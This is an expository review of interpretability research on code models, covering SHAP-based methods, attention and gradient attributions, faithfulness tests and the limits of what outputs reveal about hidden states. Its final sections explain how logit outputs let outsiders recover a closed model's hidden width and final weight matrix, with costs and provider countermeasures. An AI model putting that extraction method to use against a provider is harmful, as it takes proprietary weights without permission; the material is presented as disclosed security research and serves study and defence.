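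Li and colleagues treated all six models as black boxes and used SHAP's default teacher-forcing software, so GPT-4's scores presumably came from a similarity model, which the paper does not name. If the same similarity model scored all six, it may account for some of the agreement between them, which Li and colleagues attribute to all six being transformers. Testing this would be straightforward for StarCoder and Code Llama, whose true log-probabilities are available. The test would also help to show whether such agreement is relevant to using one model to explain another.

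Li and colleagues suggest three possible explanations for the mismatch between models and programmers. First, SHAP may be the wrong tool for summarisation, and another black-box method might show more agreement. Second, white-box methods might show more agreement, which would make access to the internals of closed models important. Some earlier studies that measured attention inside open models had found overlap with human gaze on other tasks. Third, models and programmers may work differently.

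The experiment cannot distinguish between these readings, because even a perfectly faithful explanation would not match human gaze if the model works unlike a programmer. Gaze is also an imperfect measure of importance, since programmers may look longest at code that is hard to read and only glance at a clear method name that tells them most of what they need. The study does show, at least for these models and this way of scoring them, that a map of where programmers look cannot replace SHAP's estimate of what the model relied on.

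### FeatureSHAP: from tokens to requirements and statements

Token scores are also hard to use. If a prompt asks for a function that counts vowels regardless of case, a programmer wants to know whether the model considered the case requirement, and scores for individual words or parts of words don't show that directly. FeatureSHAP therefore calculates scores for larger units. Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues (2025) described it in a December preprint, *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*, and Vitale, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) published an expanded journal version under the same title.

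FeatureSHAP has three components:

1. A splitter divides the input into features. For a prompt in ordinary language, GPT-4.1-mini marks off the separate requirements without changing any text. For code, a conventional parser separates the function's header and its top-level statements.
2. A modifier deletes chosen features and sends what is left to the model.
3. A comparator measures how similar the new output is to the original. For code it uses CodeBLEU, which compares wording, syntax and the flow of data. For summaries it uses BERTScore, which compares hidden states from a separate language model.

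FeatureSHAP turns these similarities into scores that add up to 1. In one example, GPT-4.1-nano summarised a Python method called `create_instance` as creating a new compute instance and waiting for the operation to complete. The method's header received 46% of the credit, while a line that stored the operation's name received none.

GPT-4.1-mini does not always split a prompt the same way. Over ten attempts per prompt, its most common split appeared 86% of the time on average, but only 20% of the time for some prompts. A different split changes what each score refers to, so unstable splits make the explanation unstable. The model's splits were closer to a human's than those from a simple rule that cut at the end of each sentence.

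Vitale and colleagues tested FeatureSHAP on GPT-4.1-nano, a small closed model, and on three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight family. The models wrote Python functions from descriptions and summarised existing ones. Nobody knows the true importance of each feature, so the researchers added a feature that should have none. In one test they added a nonsensical sentence, such as one about zebras navigating caves, and in a harder test they added a requirement or piece of code from another problem. They kept only the cases in which the model's output stayed exactly the same, and measured how much credit FeatureSHAP gave the added feature.

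They compared FeatureSHAP with random scores, with TokenSHAP's token scores added up over each feature, and with GPT-5-mini, which read the prompt and output and estimated the scores without querying the model under study. The preprint had no comparison with TokenSHAP. This is the average share of credit that each method gave to the irrelevant feature in the harder test:

| Task and model | FeatureSHAP | TokenSHAP | GPT-5-mini's estimate | Random |
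|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 1.8% | 9.8% | 2.5% | 14.6% |
| Writing code, GPT-4.1-nano | 2.5% | 10.7% | 1.4% | 16.3% |
| Summarising, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 1.7% | 4.9% | 2.2% | 16.6% |
| Summarising, GPT-4.1-nano | 3.5% | 12.3% | 3.1% | 19.0% |

FeatureSHAP gave the irrelevant feature less credit than TokenSHAP or random scoring did for every model and task, and gave it none in at least half of the cases. GPT-5-mini came close to FeatureSHAP, and for code written by GPT-4.1-nano the difference between them was not statistically significant. As Vitale and colleagues point out, GPT-5-mini can identify a sentence that looks out of place without any information about how the other model used it. Giving the irrelevant feature little credit is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness.

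To save time, Vitale and colleagues also set FeatureSHAP's sampling ratio to 0, which limits it to what they call the essential combinations. In their cost measurements, it then made about seven queries per code-writing prompt and five per summary. Seven features have 128 subsets, so seven queries are too few to give exact Shapley values. They are enough to leave out each feature once, the procedure that credited the name and docstring with only 0.1 each. Vitale and colleagues don't list the combinations, and they say they excluded inputs with more than 12 features to keep exact calculation feasible, so the noise tests may have used more queries.

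If FeatureSHAP did leave out one feature at a time, it was almost certain to pass the test. The researchers had kept only cases in which the output was identical with and without the added feature, so deleting that feature would change nothing. TokenSHAP lacked this advantage because it removes single tokens, and a partly deleted sentence can still affect the output. The test would be more convincing if it included two redundant features that both mattered, since Shapley values should handle that case better than simple deletion does.

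In the harder test, the filter also left only 54 of 1,140 code-writing prompts for GPT-4.1-nano, the closed model. The limit of 12 features had removed about 13%. In most of the others, the added requirement changed at least one character of the code, or the model's output varied for some other reason. The results therefore cover only the prompts on which GPT-4.1-nano was least sensitive to irrelevant text.

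FeatureSHAP is cheaper than TokenSHAP. For code from GPT-4.1-nano, a FeatureSHAP explanation took about 15 seconds and cost $0.002, compared with 51 seconds and $0.015 for TokenSHAP, which needed about 142 queries. With the GPT-6 Astra figures used above, seven queries would cost about 39 cents and all 128 subsets about $7, not counting repeated queries.

Vitale and colleagues also showed six explanations to 37 people from their academic network, of whom 26 were doctoral or master's students and seven worked in industry. The median rating was 4 out of 5 for both faithfulness and usefulness, although one code-writing example had a median of 3 for faithfulness. Participants rated faithfulness by how much they agreed that the highlighted parts were the most important, which tests plausibility rather than faithfulness.

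The comments were mostly favourable. One participant would have rewritten a prompt after seeing that the model gave little weight to a requirement about regular expressions (patterns for matching text). Another worried about accepting code that handled the highlighted requirements well and neglected the rest. The survey had no group that worked without explanations, so it does not show whether FeatureSHAP improved anyone's decisions.

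### CodeQ: grouping tokens after scoring them

FeatureSHAP groups tokens into features before it deletes any. CodeQ (Khati et al., 2026) first finds the important tokens and then sorts them into concepts such as conditionals, loops, indentation and punctuation. Because these concepts recur across programs, unlike FeatureSHAP's features, which are specific to one input, CodeQ can combine thousands of explanations to look for general patterns in a model's behavior.

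CodeQ explains one predicted token at a time. It starts with an empty context and repeatedly adds the earlier token that most increases the probability of the prediction, until the model makes the same prediction from the selected tokens alone. For a predicted `else`, for example, the selected tokens included `if`. Like Sivand, CodeQ searches for sufficient code, but it adds tokens to an empty context instead of removing code from the program. It shares Sivand's weakness that the selected tokens may not be necessary.

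CodeQ's search uses only inputs and probabilities, but the method as a whole needs much more access than FeatureSHAP. It needs the probability of a chosen token after any selection of earlier tokens, even when the model would normally predict a different token. Khati and colleagues also trained their models further on inputs with randomly missing tokens, so that the models would behave sensibly on fragments. This training requires the weights in practice, and it took 60,000 steps for codeparrot-small, a model with 110 million parameters that completes Python code. CodeQ then explains the retrained network, which may rely on different tokens than the original.

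Khati and colleagues applied CodeQ to about 12,000 code sequences generated by codeparrot-small. The model relied on indentation and punctuation far more often than on conditional logic, and its predictions of loops depended mainly on loop-related tokens already in the prompt. Sorting tokens into concepts more than halved the Shannon entropy of the explanations, a measure of uncertainty that is higher when importance is spread over many items. This is weak evidence for the concepts themselves, because merging items into fewer groups can never increase entropy.

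In a separate study, also with 37 participants, Khati and colleagues compared CodeQ's explanations with those of human developers. For code completion, the overlap was 0.074 on a scale where 1 means both chose the same items. This is equivalent to agreeing on 2 of the 27 items chosen by either. For BART-large, a model that wrote tests for Java methods, the overlap was 0.306. Both models are far smaller than GPT-4, so the models programmers now use may not rely on indentation as these two did. Checking that with CodeQ would require a large open-weight model and enough computing power to retrain it.

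## Attention, gradients and perturbation compared on the same code generators

A researcher who has an open model's parameters can score the words of a prompt without deleting any of them. The model computes attention weights whenever it runs, and computing gradients takes one additional pass. Because both come from inside the model, researchers might expect them to identify the important words better than trial deletions do.

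*Do Large Language Models Pay Similar Attention Like Human Programmers* (Kou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared all three approaches by applying twelve attribution methods to models that write Python functions from short English descriptions. Five of the models were open (InCoder, PolyCoder, CodeGen, CodeParrot and GPT-J, with 1.3 to 6 billion parameters), and the sixth was GPT-4. The 1,138 tasks came from two public benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. The paper calls every importance score "model attention", which can confuse readers because only six of the twelve methods use the transformer's attention mechanism.

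### Three ways to score a word

An attention step consists of several heads that work in parallel. To update one token's vector, each head computes a query vector *q* from that token and a key vector *k* from every token it can draw on. The weight on token *j* is:

a_j = exp(q · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q · k_m / √d)

Here *d* is the length of the vectors. The weights add up to 1, and the head multiplies each token's "value" vector by its weight and adds up the results. CodeGen has 32 layers of 32 heads, so it produces 1,024 sets of weights for every token it writes. Using the weights as importance scores means combining these sets, and researchers have not agreed on how to do that. Some use only the first layer, which they take to capture individual words, and others add up all layers to include links between distant tokens. Kou and colleagues tried the first layer, the last layer and all layers,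 adding up the heads each time. They tried each option with the weights from reading the description and with those from writing the code, for a total of six methods.

They also tested four gradient methods, which are the reading and writing versions of Saliency and Input × Gradient. Saliency uses the gradient of the output with respect to a token's starting vector, and Input × Gradient multiplies that gradient by the vector. A plain gradient can miss an important input once the output has levelled off. Suppose a model's score equals *x* up to 1 and then stays at 1. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, even though raising *x* from 0 to 2 took the score from 0 to 1.

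Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, avoid this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline x′, such as a blank input, to the actual input x:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂x_i dt

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The attributions always add up to F(x) − F(x′), the change in the model's score. A token's attribution is the sum of the attributions for all the numbers in its vector.

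Kou and colleagues describe integrated gradients but did not test them. Cito and colleagues, who got no useful explanations from them at Facebook, suspect the problem is the path the method follows from a blank baseline to the input. For a photograph, the points along that path are darker versions of the same image, but no token exists halfway between a blank token and a keyword. They published no data on this, and the same objection applies to ordinary text, where Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found integrated gradients about as good as simpler gradient methods.

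The remaining two methods, SHAP and BERT masking, use perturbation, and only these work on GPT-4. SHAP uses 50 altered prompts per explanation. BERT masking replaces each word in turn with the word BERT predicts is most likely in that position. The code model then generates the program again, and the replaced word's score depends on how much the new program's text differs from the original's.

### Agreement with programmers

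Kou and colleagues compared the scores with words that programmers considered essential. Two of the authors, each with more than five years of Python experience, labelled the descriptions independently. After the first 20, they agreed to mark four kinds of words: data types, operations, conditions, and properties such as "first" or "all". They then labelled the rest and resolved their disagreements. Their agreement before discussion was substantial (Cohen's kappa of 0.68 to 0.73, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), and a third author checked 164 tasks. On average they marked seven words in a description of about 30. These labels record which words the authors thought should matter, whereas the eye-tracking data that Li and colleagues used measured what programmers read.

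The table shows averages for the five open models. F1 combines two shares, the share of a method's top tokens that the programmers had marked and the share of marked tokens that were among the method's top tokens. Krippendorff's alpha also measures agreement, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none.

| Method | F1, top 5 tokens | F1, top 10 | F1, top 20 | Alpha, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
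| BERT masking | 45.7% | 51.4% | 52.1% | 0.26 |
| SHAP | 30.6% | 41.5% | 48.0% | 0.18 |
| Gradients (four methods) | 37.5–38.3% | 46.0–47.9% | 48.0–49.2% | 0.28–0.31 |
| Attention (six methods) | 24.4–33.2% | 39.8–47.2% | 50.3–51.4% | 0.14–0.27 |

Access to the network's internals made no consistent difference. With five tokens, one perturbation method did best and the other did worse than all four gradient methods. With ten tokens, the gradient methods had a higher alpha than BERT masking, although Kou and colleagues write that BERT masking did best on both measures.

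The study has no random baseline, so the lower scores are hard to judge. Choosing five words at random from a 30-word description with seven marked words would give an F1 of about 19%, not far below the weakest attention method. When each method selects 20 tokens, it includes most of a typical description, and the differences between methods almost vanish. BERT masking's lead may also come partly from BERT's ability to guess small words such as "of", which it can often do. When it guesses the original word, the prompt stays the same, so the word should score close to zero, and programmers rarely mark such words either.

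The highest F1 in the study, 60.8%, came from the last-layer attention of CodeParrot, which solved only 3.6% of the tasks. GPT-4 solved 67%, but under BERT masking its F1 for the top five tokens was 30.0%, compared with 44% to 47% for the open models. Kou and colleagues suggest that very large models may reason differently from programmers. The SHAP results do not support this, because with five or ten tokens they place GPT-4 slightly closer to the programmers than any other model. GPT-4's BERT masking result could also be due to noise in every word's score, if the model wrote a somewhat different program on each run.

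### Errors and user ratings

CodeGen and GPT-4, the two best models, wrote 920 incorrect programs between them. Two of the authors examined a random sample of 211 and judged that the BERT masking scores could explain 57 (27%) of the errors. The share was 31% for CodeGen but only 8% (3 of 39) for GPT-4. For example, one task asked for a function that matches an "a" followed by zero or more "b"s, and CodeGen wrote code that requires at least one "b". None of the words in "followed by zero or more" had a high score, so the authors concluded that the model had neglected the condition.

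In 25 of the 57 cases, however, the right word had a high score. For example, when asked for the *n*th Bell number, a quantity from combinatorics, CodeGen calculated a factorial, even though "bell" was among the most influential words. In the other 32 errors, about 15% of the sample, the model seems to have failed to use something.

Even those are hard to interpret, because the study does not report figures for correct programs. Across all tasks, CodeGen's top ten tokens missed about 31% of what the programmers had marked. A more direct test would be to reword the prompt so that the neglected condition stands out, and see whether the error disappears.

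Kou and colleagues also asked 22 computer science students to rate explanations of CodeGen's output on eight tasks. The students saw three versions of each task description, with the top ten tokens highlighted according to SHAP, Input × Gradient or attention. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated how well the highlights matched their own attention at 5.13 for SHAP, 4.59 for gradients and 3.62 for attention. They also rated SHAP highest for explaining why the code was right or wrong, and most wanted to see it used in real work, although its lead over gradients on that last question was small (5.04 against 4.56, p = 0.05). Fourteen of the 22 still said they lacked trust in the model.

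These ratings do not fit the labels well. For CodeGen's top ten tokens, Input × Gradient had an F1 of 49.2% and SHAP 41.1%, yet the students felt SHAP was closer to their own reading. Eight tasks may be too few to be typical, or the students may have disagreed with the authors about what matters. The students did not see BERT masking, the method that agreed best with the labels overall.

### Matching programmers and being faithful

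Neither the labels nor the ratings show which words in the prompt produced the code. Suppose a model has memorised the solution to a public benchmark task and retrieves it whenever the prompt contains the phrase "using lambda function". A faithful method would attribute the code mostly to that phrase and would score badly against the labels, because no programmer would mark it as essential. A method that always highlighted conditions and operations would score well for every model, even one that ignored its prompt.

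As in Li and colleagues' study, low agreement could mean that the model works differently from a programmer or that the method misrepresents the model. Telling these apart takes separate evidence that the method is faithful.

Tests of faithfulness usually change the input and compare the result with the attribution. Comprehensiveness measures how much the output changes when the highest-scoring words are removed, and sufficiency measures how little it changes when only those words are kept. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) uses a version of comprehensiveness called the top-k drop, which is the fall in the output's log-probability when the *k* highest-scoring parts of the input are deleted together. A larger drop indicates a more faithful attribution. The paper also uses the linear datamodeling score, which tests the scores of the other parts too.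 A researcher removes many random sets of parts, predicts the effect of each removal by adding up the attributions, and checks whether the predictions rank the removals in the same order as the measured effects.

Kou and colleagues made none of these measurements, though Vitale and colleagues did check how much credit went to an irrelevant feature. A basic deletion test would have needed no access to the models' internals. Kou and colleagues could have deleted the five words each method ranked highest, had the models write the programs again, and run the tests that come with both benchmarks. But deletion tests favour perturbation methods, whose scores already measure the effect of similar changes, and they can give the model unnatural prompts.

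Huang and Chan try to reduce the second problem by blanking out token vectors at random, with probabilities based on the attribution scores. They found that an earlier test of this kind was unfair because it kept more of the text for methods with higher average scores. On film reviews, it kept about 80 words for random scores and about 20 for most gradient methods. Their version keeps the same expected share of the text for every method.

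Huang and Chan then compared eight methods on two open models, Llama and Mistral, using ordinary text. No method was clearly best on sufficiency. Their own method, which combines gradients with attention, had the best average comprehensiveness on both models, but random scores did at least as well as three of the eight methods on each model. ReAGent, the only method that needed no internal access, was the weakest on sufficiency, although Huang and Chan ran it with reduced settings to save computing time. Gradients and attention may therefore have a small, inconsistent advantage on text, but these experiments do not establish one for code.

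### The dispute over attention

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) is the best-known case against using attention weights as explanations. It argues that if the weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the prediction. Jain and Wallace tested this on recurrent networks with one attention layer, which classified texts, answered questions and judged whether one sentence followed from another.

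The average correlation between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the task. Attention's correlation with the effect of deleting each word was similarly weak. In one negative film review, the network put much of its attention on "waste". Jain and Wallace found other attention weights that shifted the attention to "was" and left the prediction unchanged. Randomly shuffling the weights also barely changed the prediction.

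The correlations were much higher, 0.48 to 0.84, in a simpler network that processed each word separately before the attention layer. They were probably lower in the recurrent network because its hidden state for "was" also contains information about the surrounding words, so attention to that position is not the same as attention to that word. The same caution applies to transformers, which mix information between tokens at every layer.

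Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted that the correlations were weak but rejected the argument from alternative weights. They argued that a network learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so weights altered for a single review do not belong to any trained model. They also pointed out that a second possible explanation does not make the first false.

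Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether a recurrent network's attention weights carry useful information by fixing them in a simple network that saw each word without context. In detecting diabetes from hospital records, the simple network's F1 was 0.40 with equal weights, 0.70 with weights it learned itself and 0.75 with the recurrent network's weights. They then trained whole networks to make the same predictions with different attention. This worked, but the weights could not move as far as Jain and Wallace's had, and the altered weights were usually much less useful to the simple network. On some tasks attention hardly mattered. For example, a network with equal weights sorted news articles almost as well as the original (0.960 against 0.964).

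Both sides can be right, because attention weights can contain information about which words are useful for a task without showing which words produced a particular prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves say their results should give pause to anyone who wants a single faithful explanation from attention. Its value to users is also in some doubt. *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (Akula and Zhu, 2022) considered only tasks where attention agreed well with other importance measures, and still concluded from experiments with people that it did not work as an explanation.

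Cohen-Wang and colleagues offer a way to make attention more reliable in transformers. Simply averaging the heads gave quite inaccurate attributions in some cases, so they learn a coefficient for each head:

score of part s = Σ over heads h of θ_h × (attention from head h to s)

The method learns the coefficients θ so that its scores predict the effect of deleting random parts of the input. After training, it needs no further deletions. It matched approaches that make many deletions for every example, and was several times faster. It was tested on attributing answers to a supplied text and to the model's own reasoning, not on code generation. Access to the model's internals saves time here, but the method still learns which parts of the input are important from perturbations.

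### Looking beyond the weights

Attention weights also don't reflect the length of the transformed vectors that each head multiplies by them. A token with a weight of 0.6 and a transformed vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.06, whereas a token with a weight of 0.2 and a transformed vector of length 2 contributes one of length 0.4. *Naturalness of Attention* (Saad and Sharma, 2023) therefore measured ‖αf(x)‖, the length of the transformed vector after weighting, in CodeBERT on 5,000 programs each in Java and Python.

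The markers that CodeBERT's software adds at the start and end of a program received the most attention, but contributed less than identifiers once Saad and Sharma took the vectors into account. They suggest that a head puts its weight on these markers when no other token is useful, since the weights have to add up to 1. Kou and colleagues used raw weights, so their attention scores aren't corrected for this.

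Saad and Sharma also checked how often strongly connected tokens had the same parent in the program's syntax tree. For the best head in the second layer, the figure was 83.4% with the new measure and 54.8% with attention weights alone. The new measure did better in most layers. It appears to capture more of the code's structure, but agreement with a syntax tree, like agreement with programmers, does not show what drove a prediction.

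All of these methods assign scores to parts of the input or to links between them. In the study by Kou and colleagues, ten of the twelve methods required access to the network's internals, but there is no evidence that they ranked the words more faithfully than the two that needed only queries. A better ranking would not have explained the Bell number error, because "Bell" already had a high score. It is still unknown whether CodeGen lacked the concept or had some representation of it and failed to use it. The weights and hidden states may contain evidence on this, but using them only to rank the words of the prompt will not reveal it.

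## What a model's outputs reveal about its embeddings

Anyone can download CodeGen and inspect the hidden states it computes for the word "Bell". With a closed model, a researcher has to infer the hidden states from the outputs. Linear algebra sets fairly exact limits on what a researcher can learn from the outputs about the final hidden state. Hidden states from earlier layers are even harder to reconstruct.

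### Log-odds as a projection

The log-odds of two possible answers, *a* and *b*, are the difference between their logits. If *h* is the final hidden state, and w_a and w_b are the answers' rows in the last matrix, or readout vectors, then:

log p_a − log p_b = w_a · h − w_b · h = h · v, where v = w_a − w_b

So the log-odds depend only on how far *h* extends in the direction of *v*. If a change to the prompt moves the hidden state from *h* to h′, the log-odds fall by:

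(h − h′) · v = ‖h − h′‖ × ‖v‖ × cos θ

Here θ is the angle between *v* and h − h′. A movement of any size at right angles to *v* leaves the log-odds unchanged.

In a model whose hidden states have two coordinates, with v = (1, 0), the hidden state (2, 1) gives log-odds of 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2. Renaming a variable moves the state to (2, 5), a distance of 4, and the log-odds are still 2. Deleting an operator instead moves it from (2, 1) to (1.5, 1), a distance of 0.5, and the log-odds fall to 1.5. A perturbation study would give the name a score of 0 and the operator a score of 0.5, even though renaming changed the hidden state eight times as much.

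A score of zero can therefore mean that the model's hidden state did not move in response to a change, or that it moved in a direction that does not affect these two answers. Scores above zero are ambiguous too, because a move to (1.5, 40) would also have lowered the log-odds by 0.5.

Real hidden states have thousands of coordinates, so a single pair of answers shows even less of them. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) measured the angle in open Llama and Qwen models by deleting one sentence at a time from prompts that asked a yes-or-no question. Most values of cos θ were close to zero, and the highest were about 0.4. At 0.4, the movement along *v* accounts for only 16% of the squared length of the whole movement. Low values are expected with so many coordinates, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.016 of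 zero.

The two-dimensional example leaves out normalisation, the step in which most transformers rescale the final hidden state to a standard length before calculating the logits. If (2, 1) and (2, 5) were the vectors before this step, shrinking the second to the length of the first would give about (0.83, 2.08). The log-odds would then fall from 2 to 0.83, and the researcher would notice the renaming. But a move from (2, 1) to (2, −1) preserves both the length and the log-odds, and in thousands of dimensions many more moves do. In the models that Chlenski and colleagues studied, the effect of rescaling was only 6% to 16% as large as the direct effect, and it opposed the direct effect about half the time.

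### Why outputs cannot fix the coordinates

Comparing more answers reveals more directions. If another pair of tokens has the readout direction (0, 1), its log-odds rise from 1 to 5 when the programmer renames the variable. With enough pairs, a researcher can follow the final hidden state in every direction that affects the output. The coordinates themselves remain unknown, because rotating all the hidden states and readout vectors together changes every coordinate and no output. A quarter turn, which sends (x, y) to (−y, x), does this to the example:

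| | Original model | Rotated model | Log-odds in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readout direction *v* | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | |
| Hidden state, original code | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) | 2 |
| Hidden state, variable renamed | (2, 5) | (−5, 2) | 2 |
| Hidden state, operator deleted | (1.5, 1) | (−1, 1.5) | 1.5 |

The first coordinate determines the answer in one model, and the second determines it in the other. The two models give the same output for every prompt, so outputs alone cannot support a claim such as "the first coordinate detects off-by-one errors".

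A real transformer has many layers that read and update the hidden states. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) proved that, for all common transformer designs, the weights of every layer can be adjusted so that the hidden states rotate and the outputs stay exactly the same. The proof uses rotations because they preserve length and so do not interfere with normalisation. Without normalisation, stretching the hidden states would also work, as long as the readout vectors shrank to compensate.

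### What many queries can still settle

Some facts about the hidden states remain true after any such change. If two models give the same probabilities for every prompt, have hidden states of the same width, and use every dimension, then their final hidden states are related by an invertible linear transformation, a combination of rotating, stretching and skewing that can be undone. This holds even if the models differ in design and number of layers. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) proves the result.

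An invertible linear transformation keeps parallel lines parallel. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) discusses how, in many language models, the step from the vector for "easy" to the vector for "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". It proves that, under suitable conditions, if one model has a property of this kind, so does every model with the same output probabilities. In code, one could ask whether the step from `<` to `<=` is parallel to the step from `>` to `>=`. A closed model's complete outputs could in principle answer this.

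The proof by Marconato and colleagues also covers models of different widths, and it shows another limit on what outputs reveal. If no readout vector has a component along some direction, the final hidden state's component in that direction cannot affect the output. Two models can therefore have identical outputs even if one stores a great deal in that direction and the other lacks the direction altogether.

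In practice, two separately trained models never have exactly the same probabilities. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves that even when two models come arbitrarily close to the best possible fit to their training data, their hidden states can be very different. The usual measure of how close two models' probabilities are, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averages the difference between their log-probabilities, weighted by the first model's probabilities, so it gives almost no weight to unlikely tokens. If one model gives a token a probability of one in a billion and the other gives it one in a million, this adds only about a millionth to the divergence, even though the token's log-probability differs by 6.9 and the readout geometry depends on that difference.

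Nielsen and colleagues prove that hidden states must be similar, up to a linear transformation, if the logits are close for all tokens, including unlikely ones. They also derive a limit on how far apart the logits can be for a given KL divergence:

(logit distance)² ≤ (4 (log τ)² / τ) × KL divergence

Here τ is a lower bound on the probability that either model gives to any token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/100,000, so the multiplier is at least 53 million. A divergence that looks negligible therefore guarantees almost nothing about the hidden states. In experiments on synthetic data and images, "student" models learned to imitate a "teacher". Those that minimised the KL divergence could match the teacher's predictions without preserving the concepts that a simple linear formula could read from the teacher's hidden states. Matching the teacher's logits instead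 preserved these concepts better.

The same problem would affect anyone who trained an open copy on a closed model's answers in order to study the copy's hidden states. Even interfaces that return log-probabilities usually do so only for the most likely tokens, which omits much of the evidence about the geometry.

### Recovering the final layer

Complete logit vectors contain much more information, and in 2024 two research groups showed that outsiders could obtain them from commercial models. The method requires a vocabulary larger than the hidden width, which is the number of coordinates in a hidden state. LLaMA 7B, for example, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a hidden width of 4,096, so it computes 32,000 logits from 4,096 numbers.

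Suppose a model with a hidden width of 2 has four tokens, with readout vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1). The hidden state (2, 1) gives the logits (2, 1, 3, 1), and (2, 5) gives (2, 5, 7, −3). A third hidden state, (0, 4), gives (0, 4, 4, −4), which is the second set of logits minus the first. Every other set will also be a combination of the first two, because those two are not multiples of each other. An outsider who sees only the logits can therefore conclude that the hidden width is 2.

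For *n* prompts, the logit vectors form the columns of a matrix:

Q = W H

*W* is the model's final matrix, with one row per token and *d* columns, where *d* is the hidden width. *H* holds the *n* final hidden states. The rank of *Q*, which is its number of linearly independent columns, is at most *d*. It equals *d* when the prompts are numerous and varied enough and the columns of *W* are linearly independent.

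Computers round their numbers, which slightly blurs the rank of real data. Singular value decomposition measures how much of the data lies along each independent direction, and these values drop sharply after the *d*-th. Carlini and colleagues tested six open models, and their estimate of the width was off by at most one for five of them. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they estimated 757 when the width is 768. Inspecting its hidden states showed that eleven directions were too weak to register at normal numerical precision.

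The same decomposition yields the final matrix in the form *W G*, where *G* is an invertible *d* × *d* matrix that remains unknown because, as noted above, different coordinates can produce the same outputs. Normalisation narrows the possibilities for *G* by placing all the final hidden states on a sphere, which *W* turns into an ellipsoid in the space of logits (Khilar, 2026, *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*). Fitting that ellipsoid leaves only a rotation unknown. Khilar used this method to recover the final matrix of a toy model with a width of 64. At a width of 4,096, it would reduce the free numbers in the unknown transformation from about 16.8 million to 8.4 million.

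An outsider who has *W G* can also calculate the final hidden state for any prompt whose full logits are available, again up to the unknown transformation *G*. This is an exception, since outsiders usually cannot get a closed model's embeddings. A linear probe, a simple formula trained to predict a property from hidden states, could work as well on these vectors as on the originals, because its learned weights could compensate for *G*.

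### The affected models and the providers' response

Carlini and colleagues tested five OpenAI models with the company's permission. OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right.

| OpenAI model | Hidden width | Final matrix | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | Recovered | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | Recovered | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | Not attempted | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
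| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Found but withheld | Not attempted | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Found but withheld | Not attempted | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

After correcting for the unknown transformation, the researchers found a typical error in the recovered weights of 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage. For comparison, random weights were off by about 0.02 in the tests on open models. The interfaces to GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 had the same weakness, but the researchers did not extract those models' weights.

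The researchers told the affected companies before publishing, deleted the data they had taken from OpenAI's models and, at OpenAI's request, kept the widths of the two GPT-3.5 models secret. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. For example, OpenAI lets users adjust the odds of chosen tokens, and it stopped those adjustments from affecting the log-probabilities it returned. Most of the strongest closed models now return no log-probabilities, which rules out the cheapest versions of the attack.

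The researchers also considered adding noise to the logits, or adding dummy dimensions to make a model appear wider than it is. Khilar tested noise on the toy model and found that it protected the matrix better than the width. The error in the recovered matrix grew in proportion to the noise, but the recovered width was still correct when the noise was about as large as the logits.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently discovered the same weakness in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They collected nearly 6,000 outputs from another version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and saw the drop between the 4,600th and 4,650th values. They nevertheless guessed that the true width was 4,096, because developers traditionally choose powers of two and faulty outputs can only raise the estimate. The first reason is weak, since babbage-002's width of 1,536 is not a power of two.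 Only OpenAI has the figures that could test the guess.

Finlayson and colleagues suggested using the leak for audits. All of a model's possible logit vectors lie in one subspace, whose position depends on the final matrix and so identifies the model. An output from one training stage of Pythia-70M, a small open model, fitted the subspace of that stage but not those of the stages just before and after. If a provider's model began to give different logits within the same subspace, the provider might have changed a hidden prompt or retrained only the earlier layers. A new subspace would mean that the final matrix had changed. Researchers running a perturbation study over several weeks could use this method to check that the model has stayed the same.

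They concluded that these benefits outweighed the harm to providers and saw no need to change the interfaces. One reason was that knowing the width does not let a competitor copy a model. Carlini and colleagues also saw no immediate practical consequences of learning this one layer, but they worried about extensions of the attack. The providers closed the leak, which removed a check that outsiders could have made without the providers' help.

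### Why earlier layers are further out of reach

The final matrix of LLaMA 7B contains about 131 million numbers, roughly 2% of the model's parameters. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover the layers below it, because those layers are nonlinear. The logits are a fixed linear function of the final hidden state, but the hidden state at the twentieth layer passes through every later attention step and small network before it affects the logits.

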